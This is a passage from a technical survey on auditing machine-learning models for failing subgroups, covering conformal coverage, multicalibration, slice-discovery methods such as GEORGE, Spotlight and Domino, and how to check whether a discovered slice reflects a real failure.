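| Measuring gaps between subgroups | Large gaps significant in all 16 diseases | Too few positive cases in the smallest subgroup |
| Diagnosing the cause | Correct in 144 of 144 cases | Wrong features examined: correct in 0 of 48 |
| Recalibrating each subgroup | Calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs | Judged by error rates instead: improved in 19 of 48 |
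| Monitoring over time | 40 of 48 changes detected | Alarm threshold set on a different population |

**Measuring gaps.** Roy and colleagues estimate the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time from n, the number of positive cases in the smallest subgroup:

2.8 × √(0.42/n).

With 30 positive cases, the formula gives 0.33. The gap between age groups was 0.11 and wasn't significant for any disease, but the test had little chance of detecting a gap that small, so the result doesn't rule out a real difference between age groups. The formula is only a rough guide. For disability it gives 0.17, yet a gap of 0.095 was significant for all 16 diseases.

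To find the cause of a disparity, the diagnostic replaces features that act as stand-ins for group membership and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether the model disagrees with the recorded outcomes more often inside the group than outside it. It then attributes the disparity to either the model or the labels, depending on which effect is larger. When the researchers gave it unrelated features, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, although the model was the cause in all of them. When both causes were present, it identified only one.

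At the monitoring alarm's reference threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random seeds used to generate patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another seed. An alarm tuned on one hospital's patients may therefore perform quite differently at another hospital.

Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap and a list of the features examined beside every result. Their percentages don't apply to real hospitals because the data are simulated, but studies of real hospitals also need to report these limits.

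Audits based on nearest neighbours check whether similar people get similar predictions, so they are also sensitive to small changes in the features, which can change who counts as similar. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) proves that a given point keeps the same k nearest neighbours if no point moves by more than a quarter of the gap between the given point's distance to its farthest neighbour and its distance to the nearest non-neighbour. In embeddings with many dimensions, where distances tend to be similar, that gap may be too small for the guarantee to help.

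### Prediction intervals that hold only on average

An average can also hide failures in a model's stated uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* uses the model's errors on n held-out people to put a band around each forecast. For 90% coverage, it sorts the errors and sets the band's width to the error at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. If a new person comes from the same population, the band contains the true value at least 90% of the time on average.

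Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, checked subgroup coverage in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers. They took the highest-risk subgroup for each of nine attributes, such as genetic risk or symptom severity, across two datasets, two models and two coverage targets. One attribute was missing from one dataset, which left 68 combinations. The abstract reports that population-wide bands covered too few people in 57 of them.

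The detailed results don't support that reading. Population-wide bands fell short for 44% of the high-risk subgroups (about 30 of 68), and bands fitted separately to each subgroup fell short for 71% (about 48). The figure of 57 probably counts the combinations in which at least one method failed.

The paper also counts any shortfall of more than one percentage point, which is a very strict test for small groups. A band that truly covered 90% of a subgroup would fail it by chance about 47% of the time with 45 independent visits. The average shortfalls are better evidence. On average, population-wide bands fell 6.1 points below target for subgroups defined by clinical risk (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9), but were on target for those defined by age, sex, education or race.

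The shortfalls have two causes. A population-wide band is too narrow for a subgroup whose forecasts have larger errors, and collecting more data doesn't widen it. A separate band for each subgroup solves this but may be based on too few people. With n earlier errors, a new person's error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). Even a band as wide as the largest earlier error covers only n/(n + 1) of new people. With nine people, that is 90%, and a 95% target needs at least 19. In one dataset, the separate 95% bands covered only 58% of visits by people with two copies of the high-risk APOE4 gene variant.

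Zhong and colleagues pooled errors from several rounds of training and fitted a band to each subgroup, keeping it at least as wide as the population-wide band. The bands reached the target for 91% of the high-risk subgroups but fell short for some crossed groups, including one with about 12 people to calibrate on.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A developer can require the model to meet a standard on every subgroup, rather than only measure its performance on each one. Let y be an outcome that is either 0 or 1, and let f(x) be the model's predicted probability that y = 1. Let G be a family of subgroups, which may overlap, and let g(x) be 1 if x is in subgroup g and 0 otherwise.

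*Multiaccuracy* requires the average signed error to be small on every subgroup in the family:

|E[g(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ ε for every g in G.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, also requires this at each predicted value v:

Σ_v |E[g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (y − v)]| ≤ ε for every g in G.

The term 1{f(x) = v} is 1 when the prediction equals v and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for half of a subgroup and an 80% risk for the other half, but the true rate is 50% in both halves. The errors cancel, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy on this subgroup. It fails multicalibration if ε is small enough, because each prediction is off by 30 points.

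Neither condition guarantees good classification. If half the people in a subgroup have a disease, a model that predicts a 50% chance of disease for each of them is perfectly calibrated there, but its predictions don't distinguish those who have the disease from those who don't.

A simple loop can achieve multiaccuracy:

1. Look for a subgroup whose average error, multiplied by its share of the population, exceeds ε.
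2. Add that average error to the predictions for all its members, keeping them between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat, because correcting one subgroup can disturb another that overlaps it.

The loop ends after at most 1/ε² corrections, or 400 when ε is 0.05. Correcting a subgroup with share s and average error r lowers the mean squared error by at least sr², which is more than ε² because s|r| is above ε and s is at most 1. The mean squared error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, which limits the number of corrections. For multicalibration, the loop groups similar predictions within each subgroup and corrects each group separately.

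Because these corrections use the recorded attribute as well as the embedding, they can give different predictions to subgroups that the embedding merges, which a new head on the same embedding can't do. This requires the attribute to be available when the model is in use.

### The cost of a larger family

The number of examples each subgroup needs grows slowly as subgroups are added to the family. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an observed accuracy is far from the true one. For at least a 95% chance that all N measured accuracies are within t of their true values, it is enough for each subgroup to have ln(40N)/(2t²) examples. For t = 5 percentage points, that is about 738 examples for one subgroup, 1,520 each for 50 subgroups, and 2,935 each for 59,049.

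Learning a multicalibrated model takes more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that roughly ε⁻³ log|G| examples are enough, where ε is the permitted error and |G| is the number of subgroups, and that the ε⁻³ can't be improved in general, even for quite small families of subgroups. Ordinary calibration needs only about ε⁻² examples, because a model can always predict the population average. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a later bound in which the number of subgroups affects only a smaller, separate term, ε⁻² log|G|.

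Rare subgroups require the most data. Both definitions multiply a subgroup's error by its share of the population, so with ε = 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population could have an average error of 100 points. Limiting that error to 5 points requires ε = 0.0005. Under the ε⁻³ bound, this takes a million times as much data as limiting the error to 5 points for the population as a whole. The bound describes the worst case, and an easier problem may need far less data.

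### Why no test can cover every subset

Subgroup tests have to be limited to a chosen family of subsets, because only a classifier that never makes a mistake could meet a guarantee for every possible subset. The inputs a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subset, and its accuracy on them is zero.

No finite test can establish that a classifier has no failing subgroups. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n random test examples, its true error rate could still be about 3/n, since a classifier with that error rate gets all n right about 5% of the time. A classifier with a perfect score on 10,000 examples could still be wrong on every input in a subgroup that makes up 3 in every 10,000 inputs.

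A useful guarantee therefore has to cover a limited family of subsets, such as those defined by the recorded attributes. The family can even be infinite if it is simple enough relative to the amount of data. For example, it could contain every set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary in the embedding space. But a ResNet-50 embedding has so many dimensions that one of these boundaries would almost certainly separate all the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers in a test set of 2,000 images, even if the mistakes had nothing in common.

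## Finding unlabelled subgroups by clustering an embedding

An audit by recorded attributes can only examine subgroups that someone thought to record. *Slice discovery* is an automatic search for other subgroups on which a model does badly. No test can cover every possible subset, so these searches mostly consider inputs that lie close together in an embedding space, on the assumption that neighbours share something a person would recognise. Most methods follow four steps:

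1. Embed a labelled test set, using the model's own feature extractor or a different one.
2. Group the embeddings by position, usually together with each input's label, prediction or loss.
3. Rank the groups by how badly the model does on them.
4. Describe the worst groups, by looking at their members or by matching them to phrases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested an early version of this approach using k-means. It picked out collapsed lungs without drains but failed on bone X-rays. Later methods group the points better, but their success depends at least as much on the embedding as on how they group the points.

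### GEORGE: clustering one class at a time

Sohoni and colleagues call their method GEORGE. It takes an ordinarily trained network and clusters the embeddings of each class separately.

This makes mixed-in subgroups easier to find. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, 30 rare members of class A were scattered among the points of class B. If we remove the B points, those 30 are about 10 units from the rest of class A, and almost any clustering method will separate them. An isolated subgroup is just as easy to find, but a subgroup merged with the rest of A remains hidden.

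GEORGE first compresses the embeddings with UMAP or reduces each one to a single number, the *loss component*, which measures how far the embedding is from the decision boundary and on which side. It then fits Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters to each class and keeps the number of clusters with the best average silhouette.

Standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore *over-clusters* by splitting every cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes its own cluster if it is large enough and separating it improves the silhouette of its points. Splitting too finely can also lower accuracy on the worst subgroup. When Sohoni and colleagues fixed the number of clusters per class on their digit task and retrained the network on the result, accuracy on the worst digit was 95.0% with 2 clusters, 96.3% with 5 and 90.8% with 100.

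The table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured each known subgroup. Precision is the share of the cluster's members that belong to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that falls in the cluster. BiT is an image network trained on a huge collection of other pictures.

| Dataset | Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
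| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Digits | 8s | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Skin lesions | Benign, needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| CelebA, BiT embeddings | Blond men | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

GEORGE reached these figures in every run for Waterbirds and CelebA, but in only 80% of runs for the 8s and 70% for the biopsied lesions.

High recall is less impressive when precision is low. The cluster that captured 91% of the waterbirds on land also contained about four times as many waterbirds on water, so it must have covered nearly a quarter of the waterbird class. The CelebA cluster covered more than a third of all blond faces, and six out of seven of the faces in it were women's.

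### What the worst cluster's accuracy reveals

A developer without subgroup labels can use the accuracy in the worst cluster as an estimate of worst-group accuracy. For ordinarily trained networks, Sohoni and colleagues found:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Accuracy in the worst cluster | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| True worst-group accuracy | 63.3% | 40.3% |

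The estimate is much closer to the truth than overall accuracy is, and a developer would see from it that something is wrong. It is still 13.5 points too high on Waterbirds and 16.4 on CelebA, probably because the clusters mix the failing subgroup with inputs that the network handles better.

However, low accuracy in such a cluster is weak evidence of a real subgroup. On both of these datasets, GEORGE clustered only the loss component, and it doesn't over-cluster one-dimensional data. It therefore grouped the members of each class by a single score, which measures how strongly the network favoured the correct class. If a network gets 90% of a class right and its mistakes have nothing in common, the lowest-scoring quarter of the class will still contain all the mistakes. Accuracy in that quarter will be 60%, even though there is no failing subgroup.

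CelebA seems to be partly a case of this. If the worst cluster had the same mix of men and women in the test set as in training, the network would classify only about 59% of the blond women in it correctly, and they would account for about four-fifths of the cluster's errors. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering the loss component amounts to picking out the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. They call this "crude but effective" when rare subgroups have far higher error rates.

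The clusters are more informative on the other two datasets, where GEORGE used UMAP. In 60% of runs on the digits, it split the 7s into two styles, and it often found a small cluster of 7s with a bar through the stem. The network classified fewer than 90% of these correctly. GEORGE had found a weak subgroup that the digit labels don't record, so the worst-cluster estimate for the digits was 92.3%, below the 93.9% for the worst labelled digit. It similarly discovered the subgroup of biopsied skin lesions, as the researchers had originally defined the benign subgroups only by whether a coloured patch was visible.

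GEORGE's second stage retrains the network with group DRO, using the clusters in place of subgroup labels. This raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Even a cluster with a precision of 0.19 can help training, because it gives the rare subgroup about four times its usual share of the group's loss.

### Spotlight: searching for a region of high loss

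d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one bad region at a time instead of dividing up the whole space. Their method gives the embedding xᵢ a weight that is 1 at the centre of the spotlight, μ, and falls to 0 farther away:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

A larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The method then chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S,

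where ℓᵢ is the loss on input i and S is a minimum size. Without the minimum, the best spotlight would contain only the single input with the highest loss. The search starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink. To find another region, it reduces the loss of the inputs it has already covered and starts again. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

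The position requirement helps filter out wrong labels. In a set of Amazon reviews, almost all the individual reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled, such as complaints with a 4- or 5-star rating. The first spotlight instead contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English sentences consistently classified as negative. In a gender-prediction task on pictures of faces, five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces.

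Spotlight can find groups that include several classes, whereas GEORGE can only divide a class into smaller parts. On ImageNet, Spotlight found sets of images, such as tools, dogs, and people at work, in which the network confused related classes. GEORGE failed on the same images because there were only 50 per class.

But ignoring the class labels makes subgroups harder to find when they are mixed in with other points. When the 30 rare points are scattered through B's cloud, the error rate there is 30/530, or 5.7%, so a spotlight covers mostly correct predictions. If the 30 points form their own cluster beside B, a small spotlight can cover only errors.

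The minimum size also limits what Spotlight can find. d'Eon and colleagues set this minimum, S, to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, after finding that much smaller spotlights had no visible theme and much larger ones included too much. No weight can exceed 1, so a spotlight on 50,000 ImageNet pictures must cover at least 1,000. A failing subgroup of 100 pictures could supply at most a tenth of the spotlight's weight.

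The evidence for Spotlight comes mostly from inspecting its results. d'Eon and colleagues judged its groups more coherent than GEORGE's on the faces, but found considerable overlap on the reviews. They described their results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset as ambiguous.

### Domino: modelling position, label and prediction together

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, divides the whole space, as GEORGE does, but takes the model's errors into account while forming the groups. It assumes that each input belongs to one hidden slice Sⱼ. Within a slice, the embedding z follows a Gaussian distribution, and the true label y and the predicted label ŷ each have fixed probabilities. Domino looks for the slices that maximise

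Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

The weight γ sets the balance between coherence and error. With γ = 0, the labels and predictions have no effect, and Domino becomes an ordinary Gaussian mixture that groups similar inputs whether or not the model classifies them correctly. A large γ favours slices in which nearly every input has the same label and the same prediction, such as waterbirds that the model called landbirds, even if the inputs look less alike.

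Suppose the model calls a picture "landbird", and this prediction has a probability of 90% in one slice and 10% in another. With γ = 1, the prediction favours the first slice by a factor of 9. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

Position can have just as strong an effect when the embedding has many dimensions. Domino usually compresses large embeddings to 128 dimensions. If the centres of two slices differ by only 0.6 standard deviations in each dimension, the position of a point at one centre is about 10 billion times as likely under its own slice as under the other. Eyuboglu and colleagues had also tried a simpler method, adding the loss to the embedding as one more coordinate before clustering. This often failed, probably because the other coordinates outweighed it.

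Domino fits 25 slices and ranks them by the total difference between the label probabilities and the prediction probabilities. A slice of waterbirds that the model classifies as landbirds gets the maximum score. A slice split evenly between misclassified waterbirds and misclassified landbirds would score zero, although every prediction in it is wrong. Domino makes such mixtures unlikely by starting each slice with a single combination of label and prediction and using a large γ.

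To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for its most common class. It then finds the closest match among thousands of phrases embedded in the same space. For natural images, the top phrase was the exact name of the planted subgroup, or a synonym, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure.

### The 1,235 tests

Eyuboglu and colleagues also built the first large quantitative evaluation of slice discovery. They took natural images, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity with detailed labels, introduced a flaw into each training set, trained a classifier, and ran the search without the subgroup labels. Of the 1,235 tests, 706 involved a spurious correlation, 327 a subgroup with many wrong labels, and 202 a rare subgroup.

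Domino identified 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This may understate its usefulness, since a trained classifier can have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and finding those did not raise its score. But the main score was *precision-at-10*, the share of a slice's ten strongest members that belong to the planted subgroup. A method can score perfectly by finding ten members of a subgroup of thousands, which may be enough to recognise the subgroup but not to measure accuracy on it.

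Domino's mixture model reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.639 on rare and mislabelled subgroups in natural images when every method searched the same CLIP embeddings. That was about twice the score of the next best method, GEORGE, although GEORGE normally searches the classifier's own features. On spurious correlations, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorts the inputs by true and predicted label without using an embedding.

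The baseline's success makes sense when one subgroup accounts for most errors of one kind. If the Waterbirds test set had equal numbers of waterbirds on land and water, the accuracies Le and colleagues measured for the old head imply that 89% of the missed waterbirds would be on land, and a developer could notice the pattern by looking through the mistakes. If the test set had the training set's mix of backgrounds, waterbirds on land would be a minority of the missed waterbirds, and a search that also uses position in the embedding would help more.

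### The model's own features or an outside embedding

A search can use the embeddings of the classifier under test or those of another model. The results point in different directions.

Eyuboglu and colleagues changed only the embedding that Domino groups. For trained classifiers on natural images, the classifier's own activations scored nearly 15 percentage points lower than either CLIP or BiT. The gap was much smaller where a spurious correlation caused the failure. On chest X-rays, too, the classifier's activations did worst on rare and mislabelled subgroups but were competitive on spurious correlations.

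This is probably because a classifier's features mostly contain what it has learned to use. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to detect them, so its embeddings reflect whether a drain is present. But a classifier that has seen a rare subgroup only a few times may never have learned what distinguishes it. A model trained on millions of other images is more likely to have learned that distinction.

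Part of the 15-point gap may come from weak classifiers. For the image tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained small networks from random starting weights for at most ten epochs. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, and these networks probably had richer features.

Sohoni and colleagues got much better results on CelebA by clustering BiT embeddings instead of their own network's. Precision for blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93, although recall fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Retraining on the new clusters gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true labels. The ordinary network's accuracy in its worst cluster was 33.9%, about 6 points below its true worst-group accuracy, whereas clustering its own embeddings had given a figure 16 points too high.

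This seems to conflict with Domino's results, because the failure on blond men comes from a spurious correlation, where a classifier's own features should do well. Part of the explanation is that GEORGE had reduced those features to the loss component, so BiT was compared with a single number. The rest is probably that clustering depends on the largest differences between points, so features can contain gender without k-means separating men from women. The probes in *BiasFlow* showed that the features of similar networks do contain gender. In BiT's embeddings, the difference between men and women was large enough for k-means to find.

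On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the network's own features. When GEORGE clustered BiT embeddings of the handwritten digits, it never separated the 8s into their own cluster. BiT was trained on photographs, in which the shape of a digit rarely matters, while a network trained on digits has to represent those shapes. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that these tasks needed task-specific features.

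Architecture also affects how well the subgroups separate. On the digits, a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns such as strokes, separated them well. A network without that structure, trained on the same labels, separated them much less.

Training an embedding on text as well as images can also help. In tests with simulated predictions, CLIP scored 0.570, compared with about 0.48 for BiT, which was trained without captions. For chest X-rays, an embedding trained on pairs of images and radiologists' reports scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. But when the predictions came from trained classifiers, CLIP did no better than BiT on natural images. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained new embeddings for specialised images such as X-rays because they expected the standard CLIP model to represent them poorly.

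No reliable way yet exists to choose an embedding without subgroup labels. BiT's clusters had much lower silhouette scores than clusters in the network's own features on every dataset, so GEORGE's automatic rule would have rejected them even on CelebA, where they were far better. Sohoni and colleagues suggest comparing clusterings on a small validation set with subgroup labels, but this only tests the embedding on subgroups that are already known.

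### Subgroups that the search embedding merges

Better clustering can't recover a distinction that the search embedding has lost. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share p of a class and has the same distribution in the search embedding as the rest of the class. A method that groups inputs only by class and position assigns a point at z to cluster j with some probability rⱼ(z), whichever subgroup the point comes from. The share of the subgroup that ends up in cluster j is the average of rⱼ(z) over its distribution, which is the same for the rest of the class because the distributions match. On average, the subgroup therefore makes up a share p of every cluster, however many clusters there are.

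Using predictions as well, as Domino does, helps a little. If the model is wrong on a share e₁ of the subgroup and e₂ of the rest, the subgroup makes up

pe₁ / (pe₁ + (1 − p)e₂)

of the errors in that class. For a subgroup that makes up 10% of the class, with error rates of 40% and 5%, this is 47%. But a plain list of the model's mistakes would have the same mix, so the embedding adds nothing.

By the earlier separability bound, a subgroup with lower accuracy than the rest of its class must be at least partly separable in the classifier's own features, though clustering may miss the direction that separates it. The bound doesn't apply to an embedding from a different model. If X-rays with and without a chest drain have the same embeddings in that model, the classifier could fail on every patient without a drain, and clustering couldn't separate the two groups. Searching both models' embeddings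 reduces the risk of missing a subgroup but doesn't remove it.

None of these methods is designed to find merged subgroups that cause no errors on the current task. Even if an outside embedding placed bicycles and motorcycles in separate clusters, neither cluster would rank as a failure.

### Clustering the mistakes by concept

Two methods from 2026 search for subgroups in a different space. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) is designed for *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetrical, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. A wrong answer can therefore often be traced to a wrong concept.

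CB-SLICE looks only at inputs that the model misclassified. For each one, it sets a concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change in each case. If c is the model's original probability for the concept, the score is

(1 − c) × change when absent + c × change when present.

CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average scores in each class and clusters the model's mistakes by its predictions for those concepts. Two extra loss terms encourage the members of a slice to share both true and predicted concepts. To explain a slice, the method changes one concept at a time and records which changes would move the slice's members to another slice.

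CB-SLICE's explanations refer to concepts that the classifier uses, whereas CLIP-based descriptions come from a separate model and may name something the classifier never used. Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods across several benchmarks, and that keeping only the influential concepts substantially improved the results.

The method has two limitations. First, a subgroup's error rate can't be calculated from a cluster of mistakes alone, because the cluster leaves out the correct predictions. Fifty similar mistakes could come from a subgroup of 60 inputs, which would be a serious failure, or from one of 6,000, where the error rate would be below 1%. Second, the search can only use concepts on the model's list. If the list for a bird classifier describes only beaks and feathers, the search will find waterbirds on land only if the background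 affects the beak and feather predictions.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) works without a test set. It generates pictures that strongly activate a class, then uses a language model to describe what the pictures have in common. This can expose a cue such as water behind a bird, but measuring how often relying on the cue leads to mistakes requires real examples.

### Clustering text and predictions to guide new training data

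Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, use clusters to decide what training data to add. For each text, they join an embedding z from an outside model to the classifier's vector of predicted probabilities p, after scaling both to length 1. The squared distance between two texts is then

‖z − z′‖² + α²‖p − p′‖²,

so α has a similar role to γ in Domino. Their method links each text to its nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into communities.

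It then compares each community's mix of labels with that of the whole training set. If a label is too scarce in a community, a language model rewrites the hardest examples with that label to produce more. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process repeats with new clusters, for eight rounds in total.

On three text classification datasets, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | GEORGE | Rewriting random examples | AIA² |
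|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster tweets | 70.4% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Business reviews | 78.8% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| Hate speech | 56.4% | 53.7% | 57.7% |

AIA² beat GEORGE by 1.3 to 2.1 points. Across all five datasets, including two for recognising names in text, its lead over the best competing method on the worst group was 0.3 to 1.5 points. AIA² and random rewriting both add text written by a language model, so the comparison between them suggests that choosing the examples carefully matters.

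These figures measure the retrained classifier's performance, not whether the clusters match real subgroups. AIA² also selects clusters by their mix of labels instead of their error rate, so a cluster with a typical label mix gets no new examples even if the classifier does badly on it.

### A search that selected the easiest pictures

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a search for hidden subgroups in Waterbirds that selected images the classifier handled well instead of a failing subgroup. Accuracy on the selected slice was 98.8%, compared with 76.3% on average and 57.3% on the worst group. Landbirds on land made up 97.0% of the slice, although they are only half of the landbirds in the test set.

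The reason is that the search did not look for errors. It gave a weight to each picture in one class, aiming to cover about 10% of the class, and chose the weights to minimise a measure of information. In simplified form, the measure is

F = min over a of E[p(1 − p)(z − ab)²].

Here p is the predicted probability of a waterbird, z is the classifier's score for the bird, and b is CLIP's score for water or land in the background. The term (z − ab)² is small when the background score alone nearly determines the bird score. Low information was meant to identify pictures in which the two scores are hard to tell apart.

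But F is also small when the classifier is confident. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a confident prediction can lower F by a factor of 25 even if the background has no effect. Landbirds on land are the easiest pictures for this classifier, so they are likely to have a small F for this reason.

A control supports this explanation. When Mansouri replaced the background score with a score along a random direction, F was 0.006 instead of 0.005, a difference that could be due to chance. The resulting slice was also 94.4% landbirds on land, so the background score seems to have had little influence on the choice.

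Mansouri was looking for groups that seem safe but might depend on the background, and doesn't present the slice as a failing subgroup. In a separate experiment with other classifiers, Mansouri pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds. Accuracy on birds from the waterbirds-on-water group was 93.2% with a different water background but only 40.6% with a land background. The equivalent drop for landbirds on land was 26.7 points, about half as large. Mansouri did not test whether the pictures in the discovered slice were unusually sensitive to such changes.

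The same weighting procedure worked much better as an error search when Mansouri had it maximise the loss. Landbirds on water made up 58.4% of the resulting slice on average. In two of the five runs, the search chose the waterbird class, so those slices contained no landbirds. In the other three, landbirds on water must have averaged about 97% of the slice.

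## Testing whether a discovered subgroup is a real failure

A slice search always finds a worst group, even if the model's errors are random. Before acting on that group, a developer needs evidence that didn't come from the search.

### Why the worst group looks bad

As with recorded attributes, the worst of many clusters usually looks worse than it is. Suppose a classifier has a 10% chance of misclassifying each picture, and a developer randomly divides 10,000 test pictures into 200 clusters of 50. The clusters average 5 errors each, but the worst cluster averages 11.6, an error rate of 23%.

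Statisticians face the same problem when they search clinical trials for groups of patients who respond unusually to a treatment. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls this problem the winner's curse. The estimated effect in the chosen subgroup tends to be too extreme, and an ordinary confidence interval contains the true effect less often than it should.

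The bias gets worse if the search also uses the errors to form the groups. Scoring the group on fresh data removes this bias. The developer keeps the same rule for defining the worst cluster, such as "closest to this centre", and applies it to new pictures. In the example, 50 new pictures from the cluster would contain 5 errors on average, or 12.5 if the cluster's true error rate were 25%. The new score can still be wrong by chance, but it no longer tends to be too high.

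The rule for assigning new pictures to the subgroup must not depend on whether the classifier gets them right. Domino, for instance, assigns pictures to slices by their labels and predictions as well as their positions in embedding space. If the developer assigned new pictures in the same way, the misclassified ones would go into the high-error slice, and its error rate would stay high however many pictures were added.

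*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) needs this kind of check because it forms, selects and measures its groups using the same words. It searches for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It joins each word's embedding to the probabilities that the two models gave the word, and learns 3,000 features from the result. It then keeps features whose top words, at most 50 for each, show a large difference between the models.

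Tjuatja and Neubig followed up eight of their findings on new text. If one model was better at predicting a string, such as a tab or a quotation mark, they tested whether it also produced that string more often in 500 texts it generated. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level, and all six remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight strings. Producing a string often isn't the same as predicting it well, but the new texts played no part in finding the original differences.

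An alternative is to keep the original data and correct for the number of groups tested. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that searches combinations of recorded attributes and makes this correction with *alpha-investing*. The method starts with an allowance for false positives. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each significant finding restores some. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, it doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance. The correction reduces false findings, but the measured gap in a selected group can still be larger than the true gap.

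### The returned images and the description

After a search returns a set of images, a person describes what the images have in common. That description usually also fits many images that the search did not return, and the model may do well on those.

Suppose a model misses 15% of all stop signs, and a search returns 20 photographs, of which 16 show snow. The model missed the sign in 14 of those 16. A developer might conclude that it fails in snow. But the test set contains 160 snowy photographs, and the model missed only 10 of the other 144. If r is the share of snowy photographs that the search returned, the error rate in snow is

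r × (error rate in returned snowy photographs) + (1 − r) × (error rate in the others)
= 0.10 × 87.5% + 0.90 × 6.9% = 15%.

This is no worse than average. The returned set was coherent and had a high error rate, but the description was wrong.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) tested Domino's descriptions on new images. The researchers ran Domino on ImageNet errors for six kinds of object, searched a large web collection for each description, and labelled the first 50 images that fitted it. The description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" was clear and specific, but the network failed on only 10% of the new images that matched it.

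On average, the network failed on 7% to 9% of the images that matched Domino's descriptions, depending on how Domino's captions were written. The rate was only 1.3% for web images retrieved by the object's name alone, so Domino's descriptions did identify harder images. The paper calls the 7% to 9% rate close to the baseline because the network failed on 11% of ImageNet images, but the ImageNet figure used a looser definition of failure. The 7% to 9% averages exclude descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, which were 62% of all descriptions with one captioning method and 33% with the other.

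The paper's own tool, AdaVision, lets a person revise a description after seeing how the model performs on new images that match it. Its descriptions had an average failure rate of 28%. People wrote them using the same web collection as the final test, which may have raised the rate, although the test excluded images they had already seen.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared the slices returned by Domino and Spotlight with known attributes. The network it tested should have recognised every CelebA face as a person, and did so 94% of the time. Among subgroups defined by two attributes, women wearing hats had the highest error rate, at 69%. Domino's top slice had a similar error rate, 62%, and included 64% of all the network's mistakes. But its overlap with each of the five worst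 attribute groups, measured as the images in both groups divided by the images in either, was only 13% to 24%. For Spotlight, the overlap was 31% to 32%. The slices might reflect weaknesses that the attributes don't record, but the researchers couldn't tell what defined the slices.

Labelling errors can also hide a real failure. When Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to label the attributes, it marked 7,393 images as women in hats, although there were only 2,947. The error rate in this larger group was 38%, which made a serious failure look much milder.

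They corrected for this using estimates of CLIP's accuracy. Let p be the share of images with the CLIP label that really have the attribute, and q the share of images without the label that really lack it. If the error rates in the two groups are e₁ and e₀, the corrected rate is

(q e₁ − (1 − p) e₀) / (p + q − 1).

This gave 61% for women in hats, much closer to the true 69%. For people with hats and no beard, it gave 69%, when the true figure was 51%. The formula assumes that the network's error rate doesn't depend on whether CLIP labelled an image correctly, so it can't correct the results of a search such as Domino, which selects images partly for their errors.

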